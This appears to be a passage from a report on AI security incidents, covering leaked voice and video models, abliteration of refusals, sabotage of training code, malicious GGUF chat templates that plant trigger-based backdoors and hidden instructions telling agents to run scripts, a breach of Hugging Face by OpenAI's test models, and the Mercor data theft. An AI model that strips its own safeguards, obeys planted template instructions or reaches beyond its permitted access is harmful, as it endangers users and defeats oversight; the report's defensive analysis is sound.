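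By September 4 Microsoft had taken the project down. It restored the GitHub page the next day without the speech-generation code, explaining that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no examples. Microsoft (2025) at first said the project was disabled until the company was confident that people could no longer misuse it. It later said only that it had removed the code, perhaps because nobody can guarantee that people won't misuse a model they already have.

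Volunteers backed up VibeVoice on the day the project disappeared. vibevoice-community (2025), the group that maintains the backup, links to the weights of both the original and the larger model and has added tools for training them on a new language or voice. Voice cloning is on by default but can be turned off. Anlatan could demand the removal of stolen code, but Microsoft had no similar claim against the volunteers because it had given everyone permission to copy VibeVoice.

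The withdrawal was also incomplete on Microsoft's side. In August 2026, the company's Hugging Face page for *VibeVoice-1.5B*, the smaller model, offered the weights as a 5.41 GB download. Other accounts offered the larger model, including a version called *VibeVoice-7B-hf* that someone had repackaged to work with a standard software library. A scammer with modest technical skills could have obtained the model a year after its withdrawal about as easily as in its first week.

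Microsoft changed its approach with its next speech generator, a smaller model released in December 2025. It comes with ready-made voices stored in a processed form, and users who want another voice have to contact Microsoft. According to the volunteers' instructions, Microsoft removed the model's cloning capability, which is why some expected weights are missing when the software loads it. The missing weights probably convert a recording into numbers the model can use. Every copy has this safeguard because users can't switch on a component that was removed.

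### The Sora leak

On November 26, 2024, artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, opened it to the public in protest, accusing the company of using them for publicity and unpaid testing. According to Digital Trends, they used the access tokens OpenAI had given its testers, which work like passwords for software, to build a public Hugging Face page where anyone could request a clip. The model kept running on OpenAI's servers. One user who copied the page to another address reported that the copy did not work, probably because the tokens were not copied with it.

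The page stayed up for about three hours. OpenAI removed access for all the artists in the programme, according to Quartz, including testers who had nothing to do with the protest. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, judged the incident much less damaging than a leak of the weights and code would have been. Nobody could make more clips, though OpenAI could not retract those already posted on social media.

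| | NovelAI | VibeVoice | Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| What got out | Weights and training code | Weights and code | Use of the model through testers' tokens |
| How | Hackers, October 6, 2022 | Microsoft's own release, August 25, 2025 | Testers' protest, November 26, 2024 |
| Company's response | Copyright complaints from November 2022 | Took the project down by September 4, 2025 | Cut off all testers after about three hours |
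| What others still had | Shared copies of the model | Community copies with added training tools | Clips they had already made |

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, argues that developers cannot recall such models after release, and the two weight leaks support this. But a government can make a released model harder to use. Tech Policy Press points out that most people get open models from sites such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A US ban could apply to all of these companies and confine a dangerous model to obscure parts of the internet, where few ordinary businesses would look for it.

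This argument works well for the largest text models, which need expensive rented machines, but much less well for a 5 GB voice model, which fits on one ordinary graphics card. Its user needs a host only once, for the download, or can copy the model from a friend's memory stick. A ban would probably stop most casual users, but a scammer would need to find only one copy to keep using the model.

### Which safeguards stay behind

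A company that runs a voice-cloning service can check each request at several points. The customer's account ties the request to a login and often a payment card, and lets the company ban the customer. The company can then check consent, for instance by asking the speaker to read a sentence aloud and comparing that voice with the uploaded sample. A filter can reject recordings of well-known politicians, or text that resembles a ransom demand. After these checks, the model generates the speech, and other programs can check the result, add a spoken notice or a watermark, and store a record for the police.

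All of these checks run on the company's machines, so someone with a copy of the weights avoids them. In a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA concede that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights.

VibeVoice's three safeguards, a spoken notice, a watermark and request logging, may not all work in copies of the model. The uploader of *vibevoice-models*, another set of copies, asserts that all three are part of the released weights. The logging cannot be, because a weights file cannot send anything to Microsoft. Microsoft could log requests only on machines it controlled, such as those behind its own demonstration. It is doubtful that the spoken notice and the watermark are part of the weights either. The instructions that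 came with VibeVoice describe it as a pretrained model without further training, so the code probably added both after the model generated the speech, in a step that users can skip.

The open voice model Chatterbox also comes with a watermarking program, which *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) describes as "enabled by default", though users can change that setting. *TTS-Guard* (2026), a study of how to prove who owns a speech model, notes that when the model file leaks, speech generated from the copy carries no watermark. Some researchers instead alter the weights so that the speech itself contains a mark. This mark is harder to remove, but someone with the file can still try to do so by training the model further or processing the audio.

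The refusals trained into a text model do travel with the weights, though the holder can remove them. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes a popular method called abliteration. In its usual form, a user compares the model's internal activity on requests that it refuses with its activity on requests that it answers, and finds the direction $\hat r$ in which the two differ most consistently. The user then changes each relevant block of weights $W$ to

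$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

so that the block can no longer push the model in that direction. A free tool does this in a few minutes from two lines of instructions. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

Most voice models have no refusals to remove. A text model can learn to decline a request for bomb-making instructions because the wording shows that it is dangerous. A voice model receives a recording and some text, and neither shows whether the speaker agreed to have their voice copied. "Mum, I need you to send money today" could come from a fraudster or a film studio. The best a developer can do within the weights is leave out the ability to copy new voices, as Microsoft did in December.

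### Evidence of impersonation and fraud

Fraud with cloned voices is common. In May 2026, a woman in California lost thousands of dollars after a call that sounded like her daughter in distress. Her daughter was at work, and the woman suspects that AI produced the voice. *AI ‘voice cloning’ scams are on the rise* (Duffy, 2026) reports the case and gives the FBI's total for AI-related scams in the United States in 2025 as over $893 million. That total includes fake emails and romance scams, so the share due to cloned voices is unknown. In October 2026, police said that scammers had cloned a sheriff's voice to impersonate him, according to *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026).

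It is much harder to say how much of this fraud depends on open weights. The calls are a few minutes of compressed phone audio, usually unrecorded, and even a good recording may not reveal which model made the voice. Microsoft's notice about VibeVoice is the most direct evidence that an open voice model was misused, since it comes from the developer, but Microsoft did not mention any victims or say whether the misuse involved fraud.

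Scammers can also use commercial services, which leaves them little need to run an open model. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, tested six of these services in March 2025 by trying to clone voices from public recordings. According to BGR's *AI Voice Cloning Apps Should Terrify You*, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayAI and Lovo had no technical means of confirming that the speaker agreed. Descript and Resemble AI made abuse harder, but the testers found ways around their checks.

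The evidence is clearer for images, because people publish their altered models under descriptive names. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of these models, 96 percent targeted women. Their makers often used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file. Training one took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home graphics card.

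*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, collected links to 4,216 image models. Their publishers described 1,451 of them as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. SDXL, the open model that Anlatan used for its later generator, was the most common base for the shared LoRA files. The study advises hosting sites to focus on blocking harmful models before publication, because deleting them afterwards rarely removes them for good. LoRA also works on open video generators, so similar collections could form for video, although it takes more computing power.

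### The case for releasing voice and video weights

Supporters of open release point to the people whom closed services leave out. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, argued in 2024 that widely available weights bring in researchers with fewer resources and reduce the control of a few large developers. Open weights also let people use a model without sending data to another company. This matters particularly for speech, since a clinic can run a voice model on its own computer and keep its patients' recordings there.

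Microsoft trained VibeVoice only on English and Chinese and warned that other languages might come out unintelligible. The volunteers' version also lets speakers of a neglected language train the model themselves, without waiting for a company to decide that the market is worth serving. But the same tool can also be used to adapt VibeVoice to a new voice.

Outsiders can also examine an open model much more closely than one available only through a company's website. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) notes that openly released speech models have made voice cloning available to researchers and everyone else. It describes how an attacker could strip watermarks from speech using audio compression models, which are often free to download. Defenders benefit from learning this before criminals exploit it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a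 similar argument in a July 2026 letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, reported in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face, for example, used open models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on closed models wrongly classified its analysis as an attack.

Critics of the misuse argument usually ask how much harm a release adds to what people can already do. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher interviewed by Tech Brew (2024), ranked voice cloning in the middle of the risks from open models. Bommasani said the models had become more capable, but it was unclear how well society's existing defences against voice scams would work. The Consumer Reports test supports the view that a single new open model adds little harm, because a scammer could already use a company that doesn't check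 for consent.

This reply has two weaknesses. A company with poor checks can improve them, ban customers and hand its records to the police, but the developer of an open model can do none of this after release. And if each release adds only a little harm because others came before it, every release can be justified in the same way, even though together they make voice cloning free and anonymous. The added risk from a whole class of models is a better guide to policy than the added risk from the latest one.

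Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* opposes government limits on open models and considers the harm to innovation and liberty a greater risk than insecurity. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for tiered rules that would base release decisions on a model's capabilities and the conditions at the time. A tiered approach suits voice models well, because the most dangerous ability, voice cloning, is easy to identify and developers can leave it out. Microsoft's December model still gives researchers something to study and lets anyone generate speech on their own machine, but people who need a synthetic version of their own voice, perhaps because illness is taking their speech, have to ask Microsoft for help. The approach also came too late to be fully effective, because anyone can still use the older VibeVoice weights, which contain the cloning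 component.

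## Tampering with training runs and model files at ByteDance and Hugging Face

An attacker can compromise a model without copying it. Someone who can edit the training code can ruin weeks of work, and someone who can edit the finished model file can use it to attack the people who download it. Egress limits don't prevent either attack, because neither requires taking weights out of the company.

### The sabotage case at ByteDance

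ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused a doctoral intern of tampering with the code of an internal model training project in June and July 2024, and dismissed the intern that August. The affair became public in October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had badly damaged the company's large language model (Chen, South China Morning Post). ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed someone for "maliciously interfering" with its work but, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, rejected claims of damage involving millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processors. The company said the tampering affected one research project in its commercial technology team, and no official projects or other business (TechNode, 2024).

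In November 2024 ByteDance sued a former intern for alleged code tampering, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the lawsuit, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. ByteDance alleged that the intern was unhappy about how the company allocated resources. Chinese companies often sue employees, but Insurance Journal (2024) notes that they rarely sue interns or seek so much money.

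Almost all of this information comes from ByteDance, which had reason to describe the act as malicious and the damage as limited. The amount it sued for is about a seventieth of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, which fits the account of one damaged research project. But the amount doesn't show how much harm the intern allegedly did, because a company may sue only for losses it can document, and few interns could pay even that much.

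Sabotage of this kind can be hard to notice because of how training works. The software changes the weights by a small amount at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ for the direction in which the model's errors grow fastest, and $\eta$ for the step size. Someone who can edit the code could occasionally change the step size, corrupt $g_t$ or skip some of the data. The program would keep running without an error message, but the model would learn less. Researchers are used to failed experiments, so they would probably look for a flaw in their own idea before suspecting a colleague.

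Anthropic's rule that anyone who alters critical code must sign the change would help here because it ties each edit to an account. Research code is harder to protect than production code because researchers constantly rewrite it, and requiring a second approval for every experiment would slow them down badly. A less burdensome check is to rerun a short stretch of training from a saved version of the weights, with a clean copy of the code, and compare the results. Because results differ slightly from chip to chip, this would catch crude interference more reliably than subtle changes.

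### How a model file can carry code or instructions

Tampering can also happen after training, wherever people get their models. Hugging Face held about 3.3 million public model repositories in November 2026, each a folder with the files for one model. Almost anyone can upload to the site.

Some file formats let a model run code on the computer that opens it. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that saves an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can also call functions unrelated to the model. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that used pickle this way. When a user loaded one, it checked the computer's operating system and then opened a connection that gave an attacker control of the computer.

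Hugging Face scans pickle files for dangerous functions, but its scanner did not flag two malicious models. Their maker had packed them in an unusual compression format and deliberately broken the instructions partway through. The harmful part came before the break, so it would already have run by the time loading failed, but the scanner only reported an error and missed it. The models seem to have stayed up for more than eight months. ReversingLabs, the security company that discovered them, thought they looked more like a trial of a new technique than a campaign against real users. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner, though attackers can still test files against a public scanner before uploading them.

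Safetensors, a newer format, removes this route. A safetensors file holds only the weights and an index of their names, shapes and positions, with no code to run. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects any file that the listed weights do not fill exactly, so an attacker cannot add a program at the end.

GGUF, the usual format for running text models on a home computer, is less strict. The software reads only the parts of the file that the index points to and ignores anything after the last weights, so the file can carry a whole program there without affecting the model. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the exact text the model reads before each reply. The common GGUF software runs templates in a restricted environment that cannot reach the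 operating system, but an attacker can still use a template to give the model extra instructions that the user never sees in the chat window.

These hidden instructions can do harm without any malware. The security company Pillar Security wrote templates that changed a model's behaviour only when a trigger phrase appeared, and tested them on 18 models with about 72,000 queries. The trigger reduced the average share of correct factual answers from 90 percent to 15 percent, and the researchers measured no change without it. The doctored files passed every automatic scan on Hugging Face. Because the backdoor leaves the weights untouched, examining only the weights would not reveal it. If a developer used such a model to write captions for training videos, the false answers could end up in a video generator.

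| | Pickle | GGUF | Safetensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can loading the file run code? | Yes | Not by design | No |
| Can a program hide after the weights? | Yes | Yes | No, the loader rejects the file |
| Where is the chat template? | In a separate file | In the same file | In a separate file |
| Can the weights contain a backdoor? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Switching to safetensors therefore stops code from running when the model loads, but it doesn't make the template in a separate file safe. Some repositories also include their own Python code, which a user may have to run before the model works. No file format can keep out behaviour that an attacker planted through the training data, because the resulting weights load as ordinary numbers.

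A model's weights can also hide a program. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 experiment that stored malware in the least significant bits of the weights, where changes hardly affect the output. The Windows program in the November 2026 files was 11.47 MB, or about 92 million bits. Storing it at one bit per weight would use about a tenth of the 886 million weights in Clark and colleagues' smartphone voice model. A program stored this way does nothing until other software extracts and runs it.

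### Five malicious files among 3.3 million repositories

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for poisoned templates and hidden data. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day the models had 2,428 downloads, more than half of them for a single model.

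An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models, each with a remote-control program for Windows added after the weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, reports that the account published them on November 22 and 24 with clean templates and changed the templates on November 26. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of code. Pasting that line into PowerShell, the Windows command tool, would extract and start the hidden program. The program could steal passwords saved in a browser, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. People who downloaded the models before November 26 have the program on their disks, but their copies lack the instruction to print the command.

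The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained no program. When a user's message included the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window, aimed at AI agents that can run commands. This works only if the model follows the instruction and the user has allowed the agent to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

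Loading any of the five did nothing by itself, and the number of infected computers is unknown. The title of Düzgün's article refers to "2400+ Victims", but that figure is Hugging Face's count of downloads, and one person can download a file several times. The count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face took down all five on November 29, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*.

Five in 3.3 million is about one repository in 650,000. That is reassuring about these particular techniques but is weak evidence about malicious models in general, because the scan covered only what was online that day and looked for tampering only in templates and the unused parts of GGUF files. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of the more than four million models it examined. Many of those issues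 are probably careless or unusual code rather than attacks. The number of models that would harm a user lies somewhere between five and 51,700.

A check of Mir2k's templates on November 25 would have passed both, and only a search for hidden data would have caught the files. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus software raised no alert on the live files. Cornelißen notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. Most useful text models exceed that limit, though a small voice model may not.

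### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

Mir2k and timdedid uploaded their files as ordinary users. An intruder inside Hugging Face's systems might do much more damage by replacing a file that a well-known developer had published. Even users who download only from trusted accounts would then get the altered version.

OpenAI's test models breached part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. OpenAI later reported that its models had also downloaded source code.

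Hugging Face closed the weakness that had let the intruders in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity.

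Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on its site. It had verified that its published packages and container images (ready-made software bundles) were clean, but was still checking whether the breach had reached partner or customer data.

The difference is reasonable because Hugging Face builds its own packages and can compare them with the source, but other people make the millions of models on the site. To rule out tampering with those models, it would need a record of every file from before the break-in, kept where the intruders could not change it. If the logs are complete, a search of them can support the claim that nobody changed a model. The company's engineers had more than 17,000 recorded events to work through. The finding is fairly good evidence, but users had to take the company's word for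 it.

### What a signature proves

Signing a model lets users check a file without relying on the site that hosts it. The maker first runs the file $f$ through a hash function $H$, which reduces a file of any size to a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. The maker then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number, to produce a signature $s$:

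$$s = \mathrm{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},\, H(f)\big)$$

The maker publishes $s$ and a matching public key. A user who downloads a file $f'$ computes its hash and checks whether

$$\mathrm{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\, H(f'),\, s\big) = \text{true}$$

The result is true only if $f'$ is identical to $f$ and the holder of the private key made the signature. An intruder who controlled the hosting site could replace the model but could not sign the replacement. This protection fails if the maker keeps the private key on the same site, or if users get the public key from a page that the intruder can edit.

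A hash is useful even without a signature. On November 29, Cornelißen found that a model on Ollama, another site for sharing models, had the same hash as one of the timdedid files and was therefore the same file. Cornelißen could compare the hashes using the model's published description, without downloading the dangerous file. The copy was still available and showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen also advises teams to record the hash of a version they have checked and to use only that file. That would have stopped Mir2k's November 26 change from reaching a team that had already downloaded the model, but its existing copy would still have contained the hidden program.

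A model usually consists of several files, so the maker should hash each one and sign the whole list. If the signature covers only the weights, an attacker can replace a template stored in a separate file and the signature check will still pass. Pillar Security says guarantees about where templates come from are largely absent.

A valid signature also does not make the signer trustworthy. Mir2k could have signed its own files with valid signatures. Users therefore need to know whose key they are checking, and popularity is a poor substitute for that knowledge. In May 2026, an account copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and attached software that steals passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the copy showed over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a count that was almost certainly inflated.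 A check against OpenAI's real key would have exposed the copy, but only to users who knew that OpenAI signed the original.

Signatures also do not carry over to altered versions. Volunteers convert models to GGUF and compress them, which changes every hash. All five malicious repositories offered "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants, with the refusals removed. Many people want such models, but the original maker will usually not sign them. Whoever altered the model can sign the new file, but the user must still decide whether to trust a stranger.

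The most important limit of a signature is that it cannot reveal damage done before the maker signed the model. If someone poisons the training data, or tampers with the code as ByteDance alleges its intern did, the company may unknowingly sign a damaged model. The same is true if an attacker gets in through a software library used by one of the company's data suppliers.

A maker can narrow this gap by also signing the list of data files, the version of the training code and each set of weights saved during training. After an incident, investigators could then tell which data and code went into a model, and find the last version from before the tampering. But the signature on a list of 12 trillion tokens would be just as valid if some of that text, which nobody has read, were poisoned.

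## The Mercor breach and the theft of training data

AI companies buy some of the data for a model's final training stages from outside suppliers. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write difficult prompts, judge a model's reasoning and grade its answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have been customers. In March 2026, an intruder copied data from Mercor's systems.

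Mercor holds more than its experts' written work. Applicants to companies like Mercor first have a video interview with an AI avatar. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that the avatar assesses the pace, enunciation and rhythm of their speech as well as the content of their answers. These companies can therefore collect many recordings of faces and voices even if all their customers want only text.

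### How the intruder got in

The attack reached Mercor indirectly, starting with a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to many companies' AI models, used Trivy to check its code. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers say they believe that credentials stolen in an earlier attack on Trivy let someone publish software under LiteLLM's name.

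At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attacker uploaded two doctored versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store for Python software. The added code searched a computer for passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts and databases, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to alert PyPI. It also describes how the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots filled the page with junk. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

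Forty minutes was long enough because many companies' systems automatically install the newest version of each library unless configured otherwise. The security firm Snyk says LiteLLM is downloaded millions of times a day, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" caught up in the attack.

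Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts, says that the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded data. The letter calls LiteLLM a code-scanning tool, apparently confusing it with Trivy. It also says Mercor detected and blocked the activity quickly, which is hard to reconcile with access that lasted up to a week.

It is less clear how the intruder got from a stolen password to the files. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, relays a report that the intruder used a stolen login for Tailscale, a service that connects staff to a company's private network. That would fit what the malicious code was looking for, but Mercor has not confirmed it.

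On March 30, the extortion gang Lapsus$ listed Mercor on its leak site and began auctioning what it said was the company's data. Researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to another group, TeamPCP, which they think had recently started working with Lapsus$. The link is plausible, but Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* notes that nobody has established how Lapsus$ obtained the files.

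### What Mercor confirmed and what others allege

Mercor's investigators finished in June. Mercor (2026) then reported that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, very little customer information and no employee data. It did not publish the number of people affected or a list of the types of data involved. Each affected expert received a letter listing their stolen data, but that part is blank in the copy that Massachusetts made public.

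Lapsus$ claims to have far more. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center's summary, its listing offers 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. The gang also posted samples, including what appeared to be Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI interviewer. The samples suggest that it has some genuine material, but two videos are weak evidence that it has 3 TB. Reports also differ on the total. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* describes a claim of hundreds of gigabytes.

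*Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld, describes a complaint against Mercor that cites "public reporting" for its figures of 211 GB of candidate records, 3 TB of video and identity data, and 939 GB of source code and internal data. These figures match the Lapsus$ listing exactly, so they almost certainly come from the gang itself and provide almost no independent evidence of how much was stolen.

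| Material | Mercor | Lapsus$ | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records | Confirms the theft, for a small share of experts | 211 GB database | Résumés, contact details, Social Security numbers |
| Video interviews with voices | Has not publicly confirmed | Part of 3 TB; posted two sample videos | Interview recordings and facial biometric data |
| Identity documents | Has not publicly confirmed | Part of the same 3 TB, including passports | Government identity documents |
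| Customer information | Very limited effect | Slack messages and tickets among the samples | Not the focus of the suits |
| Source code | Has not publicly confirmed | 939 GB | 939 GB, with internal data |

Mercor's account and the larger claims may conflict less than they appear to. Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes a suit alleging that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. That is under 1 percent of five million, which a company could fairly call a very limited subset. A 20-minute interview recorded at 1 megabit per second takes up 150 MB, so 3 TB would hold about 20,000 such interviews. The gang's figure is therefore possible, though a gang trying to sell data has reason to exaggerate.

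### What labelling rules give away

Stolen training data could also hurt Mercor's customers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes training methods as perhaps the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The instructions that contractors follow contain part of these methods, because a lab has to explain in plain language which answers it wants its model to give.

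Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT* relays a 404 Media report on documents from a separate leak. They describe Project Lily, in which contractors organised by Mercor read and grade real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors' instructions are to train the chatbot not to act like a person or agree too readily. Anyone who reads the documents learns which faults OpenAI is trying to correct and how, without seeing the model's weights.

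Task designs also save a rival work. A lab may have tried many kinds of exercise before finding one that improved, say, its model's legal reasoning, and a competitor with the finished exercises can skip the failed attempts. A dishonest contractor could use the grading rules to write bad examples that reviewers would accept. If the stolen tasks include a lab's test questions, those questions may spread online and enter later training data, and scores on them would then mean little.

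It is unclear how much of this material the intruder got. Nolan mentioned only unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and information about their secret projects were at risk. Mercor says the effect on customers was small because many of them have the experts work on the customer's own platform. That is a plausible reason for limited damage, but other customers may have had tasks on Mercor's servers.

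### The route to Anthropic's Mythos

The only reported use of leaked Mercor material involved information about a customer's systems. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies, since the day it was announced. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) retelling in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access, and the group then guessed where the model was, using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

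Companies often name their online services according to a pattern, so someone who knows the old addresses can guess new ones, which is presumably what happened here. But guessing the address isn't enough if the service checks whether each user has permission for that particular model. The contractor's access, and whatever let that access extend to Mythos, therefore probably mattered more than the leaked information.

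Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, but did not confirm any connection with Mercor. The report may well refer to the contractors' unauthorised use of Mythos Preview described earlier. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought some leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. On that view, the Mercor files sped up the group's search but were hardly necessary.

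### Customers and courts

Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days of the breach becoming public, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This seems to conflict with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" over the previous few months. Perhaps Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab, or counts only its remaining customers.

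Mercor's other customers seem to have stayed. Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July, and Project Lily suggests that OpenAI was using Mercor in September. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier. Losing Meta must have cost Mercor something, but investors evidently did not see the breach as a lasting problem. The consequences may last much longer for the people in the recordings.

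By late April, contractors and applicants had filed at least seven class actions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), they allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. They also allege that, before the breach, Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and says it complies with all relevant laws.

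One proposed class action also names LiteLLM and another supplier, Delve. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes the suit as apparently the second in federal court under an Illinois law on AI analysis of video interviews. The law requires employers to tell applicants about the analysis, explain how it works, get their consent, and follow rules on keeping and deleting the recordings. It suits this case better than ordinary data-breach law because it applies to the interview itself, whether or not a thief ever misuses the recording.

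ClaimsHero's *Mercor data breach claim*, a law firm's appeal for clients, notes that Mercor's worker agreement sends disputes to private arbitration. If the courts enforce that clause, many contractors will have to bring their claims one at a time. Rejected applicants who never signed the agreement may be in a better position. As of early December 2026, the courts do not appear to have ruled on any of this, and no settlement has come to light.

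### Why recordings are harder to protect than text

A company can take much of the personal information out of text. OpenAI runs its Privacy Filter model over ChatGPT conversations before contractors read them, though it concedes that the filter misses some details. Software can cut a spoken name out of a recording, but the voice still identifies the speaker, and a developer training a voice model needs the voice. Blurring faces in video hides the lip movements that a video model may have to learn.

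People can change a leaked password, but not their face or voice. Mercor offered affected experts 24 months of credit monitoring, which alerts them to changes in their credit files but would not detect a phone call to their parents in a cloned voice.

Interview recordings are also well suited to voice cloning. A few seconds of audio can be enough, and an applicant may speak for ten minutes or more. If a passport scan and contact details are stored with the recording, a criminal also knows whose voice it is, whom to call, and what face to show in a remote identity check.

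The theft of one more recording changes little for people with podcasts or public videos, since anyone could already clone their voices. Most applicants probably don't have such recordings. The larger danger is a collection that matches thousands of private individuals' voices to their documents.

A limit on outgoing data would protect full videos well but would hardly protect voices or grading rules. If Lapsus$ really took 4.15 TB within the seven days that Mercor gives, it copied nearly 600 GB a day on average. Under the illustrative limit of 10 GB a day used earlier for model weights, the same theft would have taken 415 days. But a thief who wants only voices can extract the sound before copying anything out. Ten seconds of speech at 64 kilobits per second takes up 80 KB, so samples from 40,000 people come to 3.2 GB, which the thief could copy out under the same limit in less than eight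 hours. Written instructions, such as grading rules, take up even less space.

No documented case so far shows anyone using a Mercor recording to clone a voice or pass an identity check, and Mercor says it has no evidence of fraudulent use of the data. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims of cloned-voice calls rarely learn where the sample came from, and buyers at criminal auctions have no reason to disclose their purchases.

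### What suppliers can do

Simple rules about installing software would have kept the malicious code out. LiteLLM users who had locked their installation to an older version were unaffected, as were those running its official container image, which locks the versions of the libraries it needs. Waiting a day before installing any new release would also have worked, since PyPI blocked the doctored versions within the hour. That delay would also hold up urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions.

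LiteLLM has since begun signing its container images, so users can check them as they would a signed model file.

After credentials are stolen, replacing them quickly matters most. LiteLLM urged anyone who had installed the compromised versions to replace every credential on the affected machines, which would stop the stolen ones from working. Credentials that expire within hours would limit the damage even if a company had not noticed the theft.

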